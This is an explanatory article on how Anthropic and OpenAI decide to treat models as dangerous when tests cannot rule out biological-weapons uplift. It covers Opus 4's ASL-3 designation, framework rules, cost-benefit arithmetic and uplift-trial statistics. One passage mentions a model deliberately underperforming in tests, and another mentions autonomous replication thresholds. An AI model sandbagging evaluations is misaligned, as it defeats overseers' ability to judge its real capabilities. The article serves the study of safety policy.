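# Treating an AI model as dangerous when tests cannot rule it out: precautionary threshold decisions by frontier developers

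## What a precautionary designation is

A precautionary designation is an AI company's decision to treat one of its models as dangerous in a specified way because tests could not rule out the danger, even though nobody has shown that it exists. The company then applies the safeguards it keeps for dangerous models. Anthropic and OpenAI each made such a decision in 2025 because of concerns about biological weapons.

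Anthropic made the first such designation in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against model misuse and against model theft by non-state attackers. It had released all its earlier models under a lower level. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 had done clearly better on key tests than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The company had not determined that the model needed ASL-3, but it "could not rule out the need".

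OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks with many steps. OpenAI decided to treat the launch as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, which requires extra safeguards under its rules, though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, had forecast that coming models would reach High capability and placed o3, a model then on the market, below that level.

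### Thresholds, safeguards and the rule that joins them

Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find one. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that December. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, surveyed these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they share a core but also differ. For example, xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmark scores far more than most.

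A framework centres on the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the developer describes in advance. Anthropic's threshold for Opus 4, which it called CBRN-3, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's High level in biology is similar. Both thresholds are hard to apply, mainly because they describe what people could do in the world with the model's help rather than a score on a test.

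The developer sets required safeguards for each threshold. Some stop users from getting dangerous help from the product, for instance by screening questions and answers. Others protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without screening.

A threshold and its safeguards together form a conditional rule. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Part of the appeal is that people who expect dangerous models soon can agree on the same rule as people who expect them late or never, since the doubters expect it to require little more than running some tests. Developers also avoid the expense of safeguards for harmless models, and their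 security and safety teams have a target to plan for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when Opus 4 came out, is a commitment of this type. In it, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

A plain if-then rule, however, covers only models that have the capability and, by implication, models that lack it. It does not cover a model whose status the developer does not know. As Anthropic observed, such models are not rare, because determining a model's status takes longer as models come closer to a threshold, and each generation comes closer than the last. The Carnegie Endowment proposes a buffer, so that safeguards apply when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present. Anthropic had a similar provision, which applied the stronger safeguards both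 to a model over the threshold and to one that the company had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" it.

### Two errors, and who carries the doubt

A developer that must decide before it knows whether a model is dangerous can make two kinds of mistake. It can put safeguards on a harmless model, in which case the model refuses legitimate questions from biologists, each query takes more computation, engineers spend months on unnecessary protections, and some customers leave for a rival. Or it can release a dangerous model without the safeguards, and someone with modest training gets expert help with a weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

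A simple calculation shows why these errors are not equally serious. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *L* the expected harm that the safeguards would prevent if it has, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worth having when *p* × *L* exceeds *C*, that is, when *p* exceeds *C*/*L*. If the harm is a thousand times the cost, a chance of one in a thousand is enough, so a developer may be right to apply safeguards to a model that is probably harmless.

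*L* is the difficult term because nobody has a firm figure for it. It is smaller if very few people would ever attempt such an attack, if attackers can easily get around the safeguards, or if a competitor's model already offers the same help. The developer bears *C*, while most of *L* falls on everyone else, so a company that considers only its own finances will require a higher *p* than the public would.

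When doubt counts against the developer, the stronger safeguards apply by default until the developer shows that the model doesn't need them. Under the opposite default, ordinary safeguards suffice until somebody shows that the model is dangerous. The two defaults lead to different decisions only when tests are inconclusive, as they were for Opus 4. If the burden of proof had been reversed, Anthropic could have released it under the old protections.

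The default also changes what a company gains from testing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed eight developers' tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The review raises the possibility that companies test or report too little because a worrying result brings extra work. A company can avoid that work by testing little if doubt counts in its favour. Under a precautionary default, the safeguards stay on until testing resolves the doubt.

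A precautionary designation does not commit a company to treating every model as dangerous. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, alongside Opus 4 and kept it under the lower level of protection because it had concluded that the model did not come near the threshold. Anthropic also did not move Opus 4 up to the next level, ASL-4. The RSP required the company to establish that the model did not need that level, and Anthropic determined that it did not.

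### Three statements that are easy to confuse

Press coverage of these decisions often merges three statements. "The model crossed the threshold" is a claim about the model and needs strong evidence of danger. "We cannot rule it out" is a claim about the evidence, and it can be true of a harmless model if the developer has only weak tests. "We chose to act as if it had" reports a decision, which may be wise or foolish but does not describe the model.

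None of the three follows from another. A company can admit that it cannot rule a capability out and still release the model with ordinary safeguards, if its rules allow that or it breaks them. It can also act before it has the evidence. After the launch of Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not established a need for them, partly to be ready in time and partly to start fixing their faults. The test results for Opus 4 then gave it a further reason to use them.

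Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, shows how a precautionary designation can be reported as a confirmed ability. The Fortune headline presents the ability as fact, and the article explains OpenAI's High classification as meaning that the model can give novices meaningful assistance. Yet the same article quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who says that the company "can't say for sure" that it can. Barak also called the risk "very real", which made the distinction harder to report. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, kept the two separate, largely because Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, did so in the interview: "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

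Mistaking a precautionary designation for a finding of danger matters most when the developer later revises it. Anthropic said at the launch of Opus 4 that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if further testing cleared the model. Readers who took the designation for a finding of danger would see that step as a retraction, or as the company becoming less strict about safety, rather than as the ordinary result of learning more after a decision made under doubt.

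### Uplift, and why a low score tells more than a high one

Developers would like to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. In an uplift trial, one group works with the internet alone, another also has the model, and graders score the results. If the first group averages 25% and the second 50%, the uplift is 2. In its trial of Opus 4, Anthropic measured an uplift of about 2.5 for drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. The control group is essential because a model may be able to answer many biology questions and still add nothing to what people can find with a search engine.

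Nobody can run the trial that would answer the question directly, because it would have novices build and release an actual weapon. Developers therefore test pieces of the task, such as answering questions about laboratory methods or writing a plan on paper. These pieces are easier than the whole task.

A model that can guide a novice through the whole process should be able to answer questions about its steps, so a model that fails those questions very likely lacks the larger ability. But a model that passes may still fail at whatever the questions leave out, including hands-on laboratory work and getting materials. Epoch AI similarly describes a poor result as a good sign and a strong one as "highly ambiguous".

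In a rule-out evaluation, a low score shows that the model is below the threshold, but a high score does not settle whether the model is above it. To show that it is, a developer needs a rule-in evaluation, which is harder and more like the real task. Rule-in evaluations are slow and expensive, and developers had few of them in 2025.

As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and each pass removes a reason to think they are safe without proving that they are dangerous. Epoch AI found that models had come close to the maximum score on most of the public biology benchmarks, often scoring above human experts. It concluded that the existing tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but that Anthropic's precaution was largely justified. These conclusions are consistent because a precautionary designation requires only that the developer cannot rule out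 that a model has crossed the danger threshold, not proof that it has.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to bring out the model's abilities. A model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another, or with extra training or better tools. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The Carnegie Endowment points out that high scores can also mislead, because a model may have memorised answers to similar questions in its training data.

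### Events from 2023 to 2026

The practice continued after 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the safety report on a later model with skills in laboratory biology, again said the company was "treating this launch as High capability", as it had done for GPT-5.5. The same kind of doubt also arose over thresholds unrelated to weapons, which concern the automation of AI research. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed one of these, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the risks of automated research in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that days later, based on a forecast, Anthropic declared that a more demanding threshold had been met, a doubling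 of the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

Anthropic originally promised to pause development if its safeguards were not ready in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI policy research centre. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the ASL-3 protections but no longer commits the company to following its full safety recommendations regardless of what competitors do.

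| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic puts the first RSP into effect |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI introduces its Preparedness Framework in a beta version |
| 2024 | Sixteen companies have announced plans for similar frameworks, Carnegie Endowment reports |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI issues version 2 of its framework |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic narrows the ASL-3 security standard to leave out sophisticated insiders |
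| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 |
| 18 June 2025 | OpenAI announces that it expects coming models to reach High capability in biology |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High capability |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites the RSP and separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic puts version 3.4 of the RSP into effect |
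| 5 November 2026 | METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold for automated AI research |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic states in a securities filing that it has met its AI research threshold, judging by expected future models, Zinner reports |

No outside body required either company to take its precaution in 2025. The frameworks were voluntary, as Perrigo noted of the RSP, and each company judged its own compliance. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve developers, found commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its commitments. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks.

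Two questions remain. The first is how a developer can make such a decision well when its tests are weak and one of the two possible errors would do much more harm than the other. The second is whether a company will keep a precaution it imposed on itself once the precaution becomes expensive and competitors do without it, or only if outside rules require it.

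## Writing the rule for doubtful cases

A developer makes part of a precautionary decision before it has a model to test, when it writes down what it will do if the results are unclear. In the version of its RSP that governed Claude Opus 4, Anthropic explicitly stated that it would treat a model as over a threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it. OpenAI, in the framework it had issued a month earlier, described who would weigh the evidence but not what should happen if the evidence was inconclusive.

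### Anthropic's rule of May 2025

Version 2.2 of the RSP begins with a simple check, the preliminary assessment, of whether a new model differs enough from the last fully tested one to need full testing itself. Full testing is triggered by either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques. Effective compute measures training by counting better algorithms as well as more computation. A fourfold increase means that the new model performs as well as the old one would have if Anthropic had trained it with four times the computation. Anthropic used calendar time for the second trigger because it had no way to measure how much those improvements add.

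A model that met neither condition needed no further tests unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, asked for them. At this stage, a model with 3.9 times the effective compute, five months after the last full round of tests, could therefore still be released under the old safeguards, even if there was doubt about whether it was dangerous.

In the comprehensive assessment, doubt counted toward treating the model as dangerous, because Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold even after outsiders had improved it with widely available techniques. Anthropic included this margin because a customer might fine-tune the model, or a thief might steal its weights, and get more out of it months later than the testers had. The company also admitted that such effects are very hard to estimate.

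The showing had four parts:

- Anthropic had to map the most likely and most harmful routes to catastrophe, and make a compelling case that it had not left out an important one.
- It had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that a low score came from the model and not from a badly designed test.
- It had to work as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out those skills, using a version of the model without the safety training that makes it refuse.
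- It had to forecast, informally, whether scores would rise before the next full round of tests.

Staff then wrote a Capability Report arguing that the threshold was "sufficiently far away". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to accept the argument. If they did, the model stayed under the existing safeguards. Before deploying it, they had to share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

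Anthropic promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" if the argument failed. It would apply the ASL-3 safeguards and test the model again to confirm that it did not need ASL-4. Anthropic expected to use this default, and warned in a footnote of a possibly long period in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still could not rule out the risk.

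Anthropic gave no figure for "unlikely" or "sufficiently far", and where the rule was unintentionally ambiguous, the officer or the chief executive would settle its meaning. The wording of the biological threshold also created doubt that better tests cannot remove. It compared what an attacker could do with the model to what the same attacker could do with the online resources of 2023, a comparison that Anthropic conceded was hard to make in practice. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that the company was still having trouble a year later, writing in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed this threshold.

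### OpenAI's procedure

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks the company's existing safeguards do not address. OpenAI first runs automated tests on such a model, and for each test it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company relied on automation because it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and its testing had to keep pace.

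The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, or conclude that it has not if the scores stayed below the preset levels. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which may include probing by human experts, laboratory studies and work by outside evaluators.

OpenAI wrote no default for cases where the automated scores are high, the group orders a deep dive, and the deep dive gives mixed results. It described the decision as a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence and promised to take account of the uncertainty in its tests, but did not say whether that uncertainty should count for or against treating a model as dangerous. OpenAI also promised to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. That promise does not require the work to be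 finished by launch, and "likely" is a much higher bar than "not ruled out".

OpenAI leaned further towards caution in two places. If a model may be deliberately underperforming in tests, one of the responses OpenAI lists is to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's true score. It also extended the requirement for safeguards during development to models that it only forecasts will reach Critical capability, the level above High.

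Once OpenAI has classed a model as High, the advisory group may recommend deployment only if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Otherwise it asks for more evidence or better safeguards. The standard is still loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the blog AI Lab Watch, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance is required, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

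OpenAI's advisory group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them; the framework explicitly states that the group cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision jointly. At both companies, the person responsible for revenue also rules on doubtful cases. However, Anthropic's chief executive could keep the old safeguards only by declaring that the argument for them had succeeded, while OpenAI's could keep them without such a definite declaration.

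OpenAI has acted on doubt despite the lack of a default. It did so with ChatGPT agent in 2025 and again with Astra, a model it had not yet released, in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. More testing resolved the question within a month, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, places the model at the Critical level. But OpenAI chose to make the August announcement, and different leaders could have waited for the September result. The framework's wording may also soon change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising it.

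### The buffer that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, handled doubt with a numerical safety margin. The company designed its tests to trigger somewhat below the level of ability it feared. It aimed for a margin such that a model that only just triggered them would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

Anthropic chose a sixfold margin because it tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute. If a model scores just under the alarm threshold and training continues, it may have four times the effective compute by the next test. The danger lies at six times, so the model is still short of it by a factor of 1.5 when the alarm goes off. If the company had tested only after every eightfold increase, a model could have gone from apparently safe to dangerous between two tests.

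If a test raised an alarm before the next level of security was ready, Anthropic was to pause training and investigate. If it found that the test was too sensitive and that a gap of more than sixfold remained, it would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming. If the model really was close, it would keep training paused until the security measures were in place.

The calculation works only if somebody can say where the danger begins. For autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, the first policy specified a score of 50% on a set of tasks. It specified no score for biological weapons, because Anthropic and outside experts were still developing the tests. Without a defined danger level, the company could not set a warning level six times below it. Even with a good test, the company would have had to know how a model's usefulness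 to an attacker grows with effective compute, and how much improved prompting and tools would add to that usefulness.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in version 2.0, in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict confidently the precise buffer it needed, though it still regarded having a buffer as a goal. It also lengthened the interval for improvements other than training from three months to six, because the shorter cycle had pushed its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

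Version 2.2 kept the fourfold interval between tests, but without the sixfold gap that had made it safe. It relied on the words "sufficiently far" and an informal forecast to protect against a model crossing a threshold between tests. If a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step. For the thresholds on automated AI research, Anthropic used an easier task as its margin. It treated a model as below those thresholds if the model could not handle a wide range of software jobs that take a person two to eight hours.

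### A number, an argument or a judgement

With a fixed buffer, outsiders who have the figures can check whether a developer tested and stopped when it promised to. But if the buffer is too small, a model can cross the danger threshold between tests, and if it is too large, the company keeps halting work over harmless models. The first RSP deals with false alarms through new tests and an amended policy. This is reasonable when the alarm really is false, but it also gives a company in a hurry an approved way to loosen its limits.

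A policy that requires a developer to argue its case lets it use evidence that nobody foresaw when drafting the policy. Anthropic gave this as a reason for dropping tests fixed in advance, which might miss new dangers or be triggered too early. The weakness is that the company judges its own argument. Over the years, it can come to accept weaker arguments under terms like "compelling" without changing the policy's text. Anthropic promised an outside review roughly once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

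Once models pass all the easier tests, the required argument may also become impossible to make for any new model, even a harmless one. This is the safer way for a precautionary rule to break down, but it is expensive, which gives the company a reason to rewrite the rule. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite kept the argument but made it a recommendation for the whole industry.

Expert judgement handles unusual cases best, and OpenAI's deep dives can give its experts far better evidence than a test score. But if the rule gives the experts no default for doubtful cases, the outcome depends on who is deciding at the time, possibly with a launch date already set. No outsider can then show that the company broke its rule, because the rule allowed either decision.

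A company can use more than one of these. Anthropic's 2025 policy used a number to decide when to test and an argument to decide the outcome, and two named people judged the argument. The precaution was in the sentence about what happens when the argument fails. OpenAI could add a similar sentence without changing the rest of its procedure.

### The arithmetic of acting under doubt

Any such default costs money, and a company that ignored the cost would put its strongest safeguards on everything. The earlier comparison of *p* × *L* with *C* gives a way to decide when the cost is worth paying. To use it, a developer has to split *L*, the harm that safeguards would prevent, into two parts. Let *H* be the expected harm if the model is over the threshold and unprotected, and let *e* be the share of that harm that the safeguards would prevent. As before, *p* is the probability that the model is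 over the threshold and *C* is the cost of the safeguards. The developer should add them when

*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *e* × *H* gives the break-even probability, *C* / (*e* × *H*), above which the safeguards are worth their cost.

In an invented example, the safeguards cost $50 million, an unprotected dangerous model would cause $10 billion in expected harm over the same period, and the safeguards would prevent half of that harm. They would therefore save $5 billion if the model is dangerous. The developer should add them if it thinks the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1%, which is $50 million divided by $5 billion. The table keeps the cost at $50 million and uses other invented values for the expected harm and the share prevented.

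| Expected harm if unprotected (*H*) | Safeguards prevent 10% | Safeguards prevent 50% | Safeguards prevent 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50% | 10% | 5.6% |
| $10 billion | 5% | 1% | 0.56% |
| $100 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.06% |

The break-even point varies by a factor of almost a thousand across the table, but the decision changes less. A developer that put *p* at 20% would add safeguards in eight of the nine cases, and one that put it at 2% would do so in five. Rough guesses can therefore be good enough when *p* is high, but the decision depends heavily on them when *p* is low.

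### Where the inputs come from

Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks attempted in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the harm from a successful attack. In computer security, analysts can check such estimates against breach reports and records of known flaws. But sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that all three quantities have to be guessed rather than observed. The researchers concluded that they could not yet set a numerical minimum threshold for biology.

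In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the harm from epidemics started deliberately by a lone person or a very small group. He multiplied six quantities, including the number of people with relevant training and the deaths if an outbreak took hold. He then considered a scenario in which AI enabled a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. Without new safeguards, he estimated, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That comes to about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which he valued at roughly $100 billion.

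With that figure for *H*, the break-even probability in the invented example falls from 1% to 0.1%. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed Righetti's model, and their median answers imply about half as many additional deaths, which would raise the break-even probability to about 0.2%. Either number strongly supports precaution, but both are uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for yearly deaths in the AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000. His estimate also covers the harm that AI in general might do, so a single company's model would account for only part of it if others offered the same help.

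Tests do not determine *p* either. When an evaluation fails to rule out danger, *p* might be 3% or 60%. This is a problem for Anthropic's rule, which uses the word "unlikely". Most people would call a 5% chance unlikely, but in the example above it is five times the probability needed to justify safeguards. A developer that wanted its rule to match the arithmetic would have to specify how low the probability must be to count as unlikely.

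Anterola and colleagues sketch a rule that does this. Experts would estimate a range for how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and a computer would combine the ranges in many simulated scenarios. Stronger safeguards would apply if, at the 90th percentile of the results, the model raised the chance of success by more than a preset ratio, for example a doubling. Roughly a one-in-ten chance of a dangerous effect would therefore be enough to trigger them. Nobody can apply the rule yet, because the estimates for the hardest stages do not exist.

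### What the formula hides

The $50 million in the example covers only what the company spends. If the safeguards also block $150 million of legitimate research, the total cost is $200 million and the break-even probability rises from 1% to 4%. A developer can reduce this loss by exempting researchers it has vetted, as Anthropic's policy allowed.

The formula also averages losses, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as equal to a certain loss of $100 million, although a society can absorb a hundred losses of that size far more easily than one $10 billion epidemic. In addition, a developer can loosen safeguards that prove unnecessary, but it cannot recall stolen model weights. Both points favour adding safeguards somewhat below the calculated break-even point.

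Finally, the formula compares only two options, release with the safeguards and release without them. A developer could also test for another month, or release the model first to customers it knows. If another month of testing costs $5 million in delay and has a good chance of clearing the model, it may be better than spending $50 million on safeguards immediately.

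## Testing and deciding: Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, the company's ordinary level of protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which reports its tests of both models, contains most of the public evidence for these decisions. That evidence supports the caution about Opus 4 fairly well, but supports the clearance of Sonnet 4 less well.

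### Who tested and who decided

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous capabilities, tested each model at several points in training. It included versions without safety training, as Anthropic's policy required. Different versions did best in different subjects, so the team collected every version's scores in its Capability Report.

A separate group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, criticised the report, and both the report and the criticism went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer for the decision. Outsiders have less information, because the system card mostly covers the released versions and omits some thresholds and results that Anthropic considered sensitive.

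The published case also concerns only biology, although the threshold covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons too. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute. Both institutes tested Opus 4 before its release, but Anthropic did not report their findings in the system card. The US National Nuclear Security Administration assesses Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic does not publish the results.

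### The tests and their lines

Most of the tests were rule-out evaluations. Anthropic concentrated on showing that neither Opus 4 nor Sonnet 4 needed ASL-4 and that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3. It did not prioritize ruling out ASL-3 for Opus 4.

For most tests, Anthropic published the score that would reassure or worry it. The table gives the main tests for ASL-3.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
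|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial | 2.8x or less is acceptable, 5x or more adds significant risk | 2.53x | 1.70x |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Virology questions | Experts' average score, 22.1% | Above the line | Above the line |
| Weapons knowledge questions | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
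| Laboratory biology questions | Human level on all four parts | Human level on three parts | Close to human level on three parts |
| Probing by experts | No fixed line | Substantially more risk in some areas | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |

### The weapons-planning trial

The trial came closest to measuring how much a model helps a person, which is what the threshold describes. Anthropic recruited participants through two outside firms and put them in groups of 8 to 10. Each participant had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had ordinary internet access, while the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Specialists at Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

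The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%, and the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%. Dividing by the control group's average gives an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) adds that participants with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical errors than the control group.

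Opus 4 was therefore under the acceptable limit. With a control average of 25%, an uplift of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, and the Opus 4 group scored seven points lower. But Anthropic had to show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and it judged the result "sufficiently close" that it could not.

The thresholds are open to question. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, on the preceding model, says the company derived 2.8 and 5 for a "real-world" trial and then used similar values for a trial on paper. Anthropic considered this conservative. Someone with a good written plan still needs materials, laboratory skill and persistence, so a given uplift on paper should mean less in practice.

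That argument has a gap because the ratio of average scores can differ from the ratio of the chances of success. Suppose a project has four independent steps, and a model raises the chance of getting each one right from 50% to 70%. The uplift on each step is 1.4, but the chance of getting all four right rises from about 6% to 24%, an uplift of 3.8. Steps that a written plan does not test could instead reduce the uplift in practice. Anthropic conceded that it was unsure how uplift on a test translates into real-world uplift.

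Epoch AI pointed out a further problem with the upper line. Five times 25% is 125%, so no group could reach the line if scores stop at 100%, and Anthropic did not give the range of possible scores. Anthropic also offered an alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining it. There are at least three ways to read it:

- Epoch AI's best guess was the gap between the two groups' scores divided by the assisted group's score. That equals 0.8 exactly when the uplift is 5, so this line would be just as unreachable.
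- If raw uplift is simply the gap between the two scores, the assisted group would need 105%.
- It may be an average score of 80% in the assisted group, which Anthropic had registered before the Sonnet 3.7 trial as a sign of ASL-3 capability. The Opus 4 group was 17 points short of that.

The confusion hardly affects the decision about Opus 4, which depended on the lower line, but it would matter for a stronger model. If the upper line was out of reach, the trial could leave open whether a model had crossed the threshold but could never show that it had.

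The grading also affects the result. Anthropic first reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Sonnet 3.7, but gave 1.53 in the Opus 4 card, after Deloitte had updated its rubric. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's uplift in the same proportion, the figure would have been about 3.5, well above the acceptable line. Epoch AI found that Anthropic had not published the rubric, so outsiders cannot check this.

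### What nine people per group can show

Small groups leave a wide margin of error, and Anthropic did not define the ± sign in its account of the trial. The sign could mean the standard deviation (how far individual scores spread around the average) or half the width of a 95% confidence interval for the average. The calculation below covers both possibilities, assumes nine people in each group, and uses a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios.

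Suppose that ± is the standard deviation. The standard error of an average is then the standard deviation divided by the square root of nine, or 13 / 3 = 4.33 points for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. This is 0.173 of the control average and 0.069 of the Opus 4 average. The two relative errors combine as follows:

√(0.173² + 0.069²) ≈ 0.186

A 95% interval extends 1.96 times this distance on either side, or 0.365 on the logarithmic scale. Dividing and multiplying 2.53 by *e*^0.365 (about 1.44) converts this back to an interval of 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4.

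If ± is already half of a 95% interval, it includes the effect of group size and doesn't need to be divided by three. The relative margins are 13/25 = 0.52 and 13/63 = 0.21, which combine to 0.56. Dividing and multiplying the ratio 63/25 = 2.52 by *e*^0.56, or 1.75, gives an interval of 1.4 to 4.4. The same steps produce the intervals for Sonnet 4.

| Meaning of ± | Opus 4, measured at 2.53x | Sonnet 4, measured at 1.70x |
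|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.8x to 3.6x | 1.2x to 2.5x |
| Half of a 95% interval | 1.4x to 4.4x | 0.9x to 3.0x |

The decision on Opus 4 holds up under either meaning of ±. Both of its intervals include 2.8, so the trial did not show that the uplift was acceptable, and both end below 5. The chance that the true uplift was above 2.8 is roughly 30% if ± is the standard deviation and roughly 36% if it is half the width of a 95% interval.

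For Sonnet 4, the conclusion depends on what the figure after ± means. If it is the standard deviation, the whole interval is below 2.8 and the trial supports ASL-2. If it is half the width of a 95% interval, the top of the range is just above 2.8, and the chance that the true uplift exceeds 2.8 is about 5%. The bottom of that range is below 1, so the trial would not show that the model helped, and Anthropic would have needed other evidence to support ASL-2. In the card's tests of harmful requests, Anthropic treats the figure after ± as a margin of error, which slightly favours the wider intervals.

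The difference between the Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 groups is more certain than either ratio. The Opus 4 group scored 21 points higher, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 32 points under the first meaning and 4 to 38 under the second. Opus 4 probably helped people more, although Anthropic tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was likely less capable.

Anthropic could have run a larger trial to try to clear Opus 4. If the true uplift was exactly 2.53, bringing the top of the interval below 2.8 would have taken about 120 people per group, or about 270 if the wider interval is the right one. Each participant would have worked for up to two days, and experts would have had to grade every plan. If the true uplift was above 2.8, even a trial of that size would not have cleared the model. Anthropic was already preparing safeguards, and more testing would have been an expensive alternative to them.

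These intervals account only for chance differences between the people in each group. They do not account for errors in the rubric, differences between graders, or the possibility that a determined attacker would use the model better than a paid participant.

### Virology, knowledge and expert judgement

Opus 4's most worrying results came from two long virology tasks, in which the model used software tools to work through a complex process on its own. Anthropic treated a score below 0.50 as ruling out ASL-3 capability, a score above 0.80 as ruling it in, and anything in between as a reason for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task, which was above the rule-in threshold, and 0.72 on the other.

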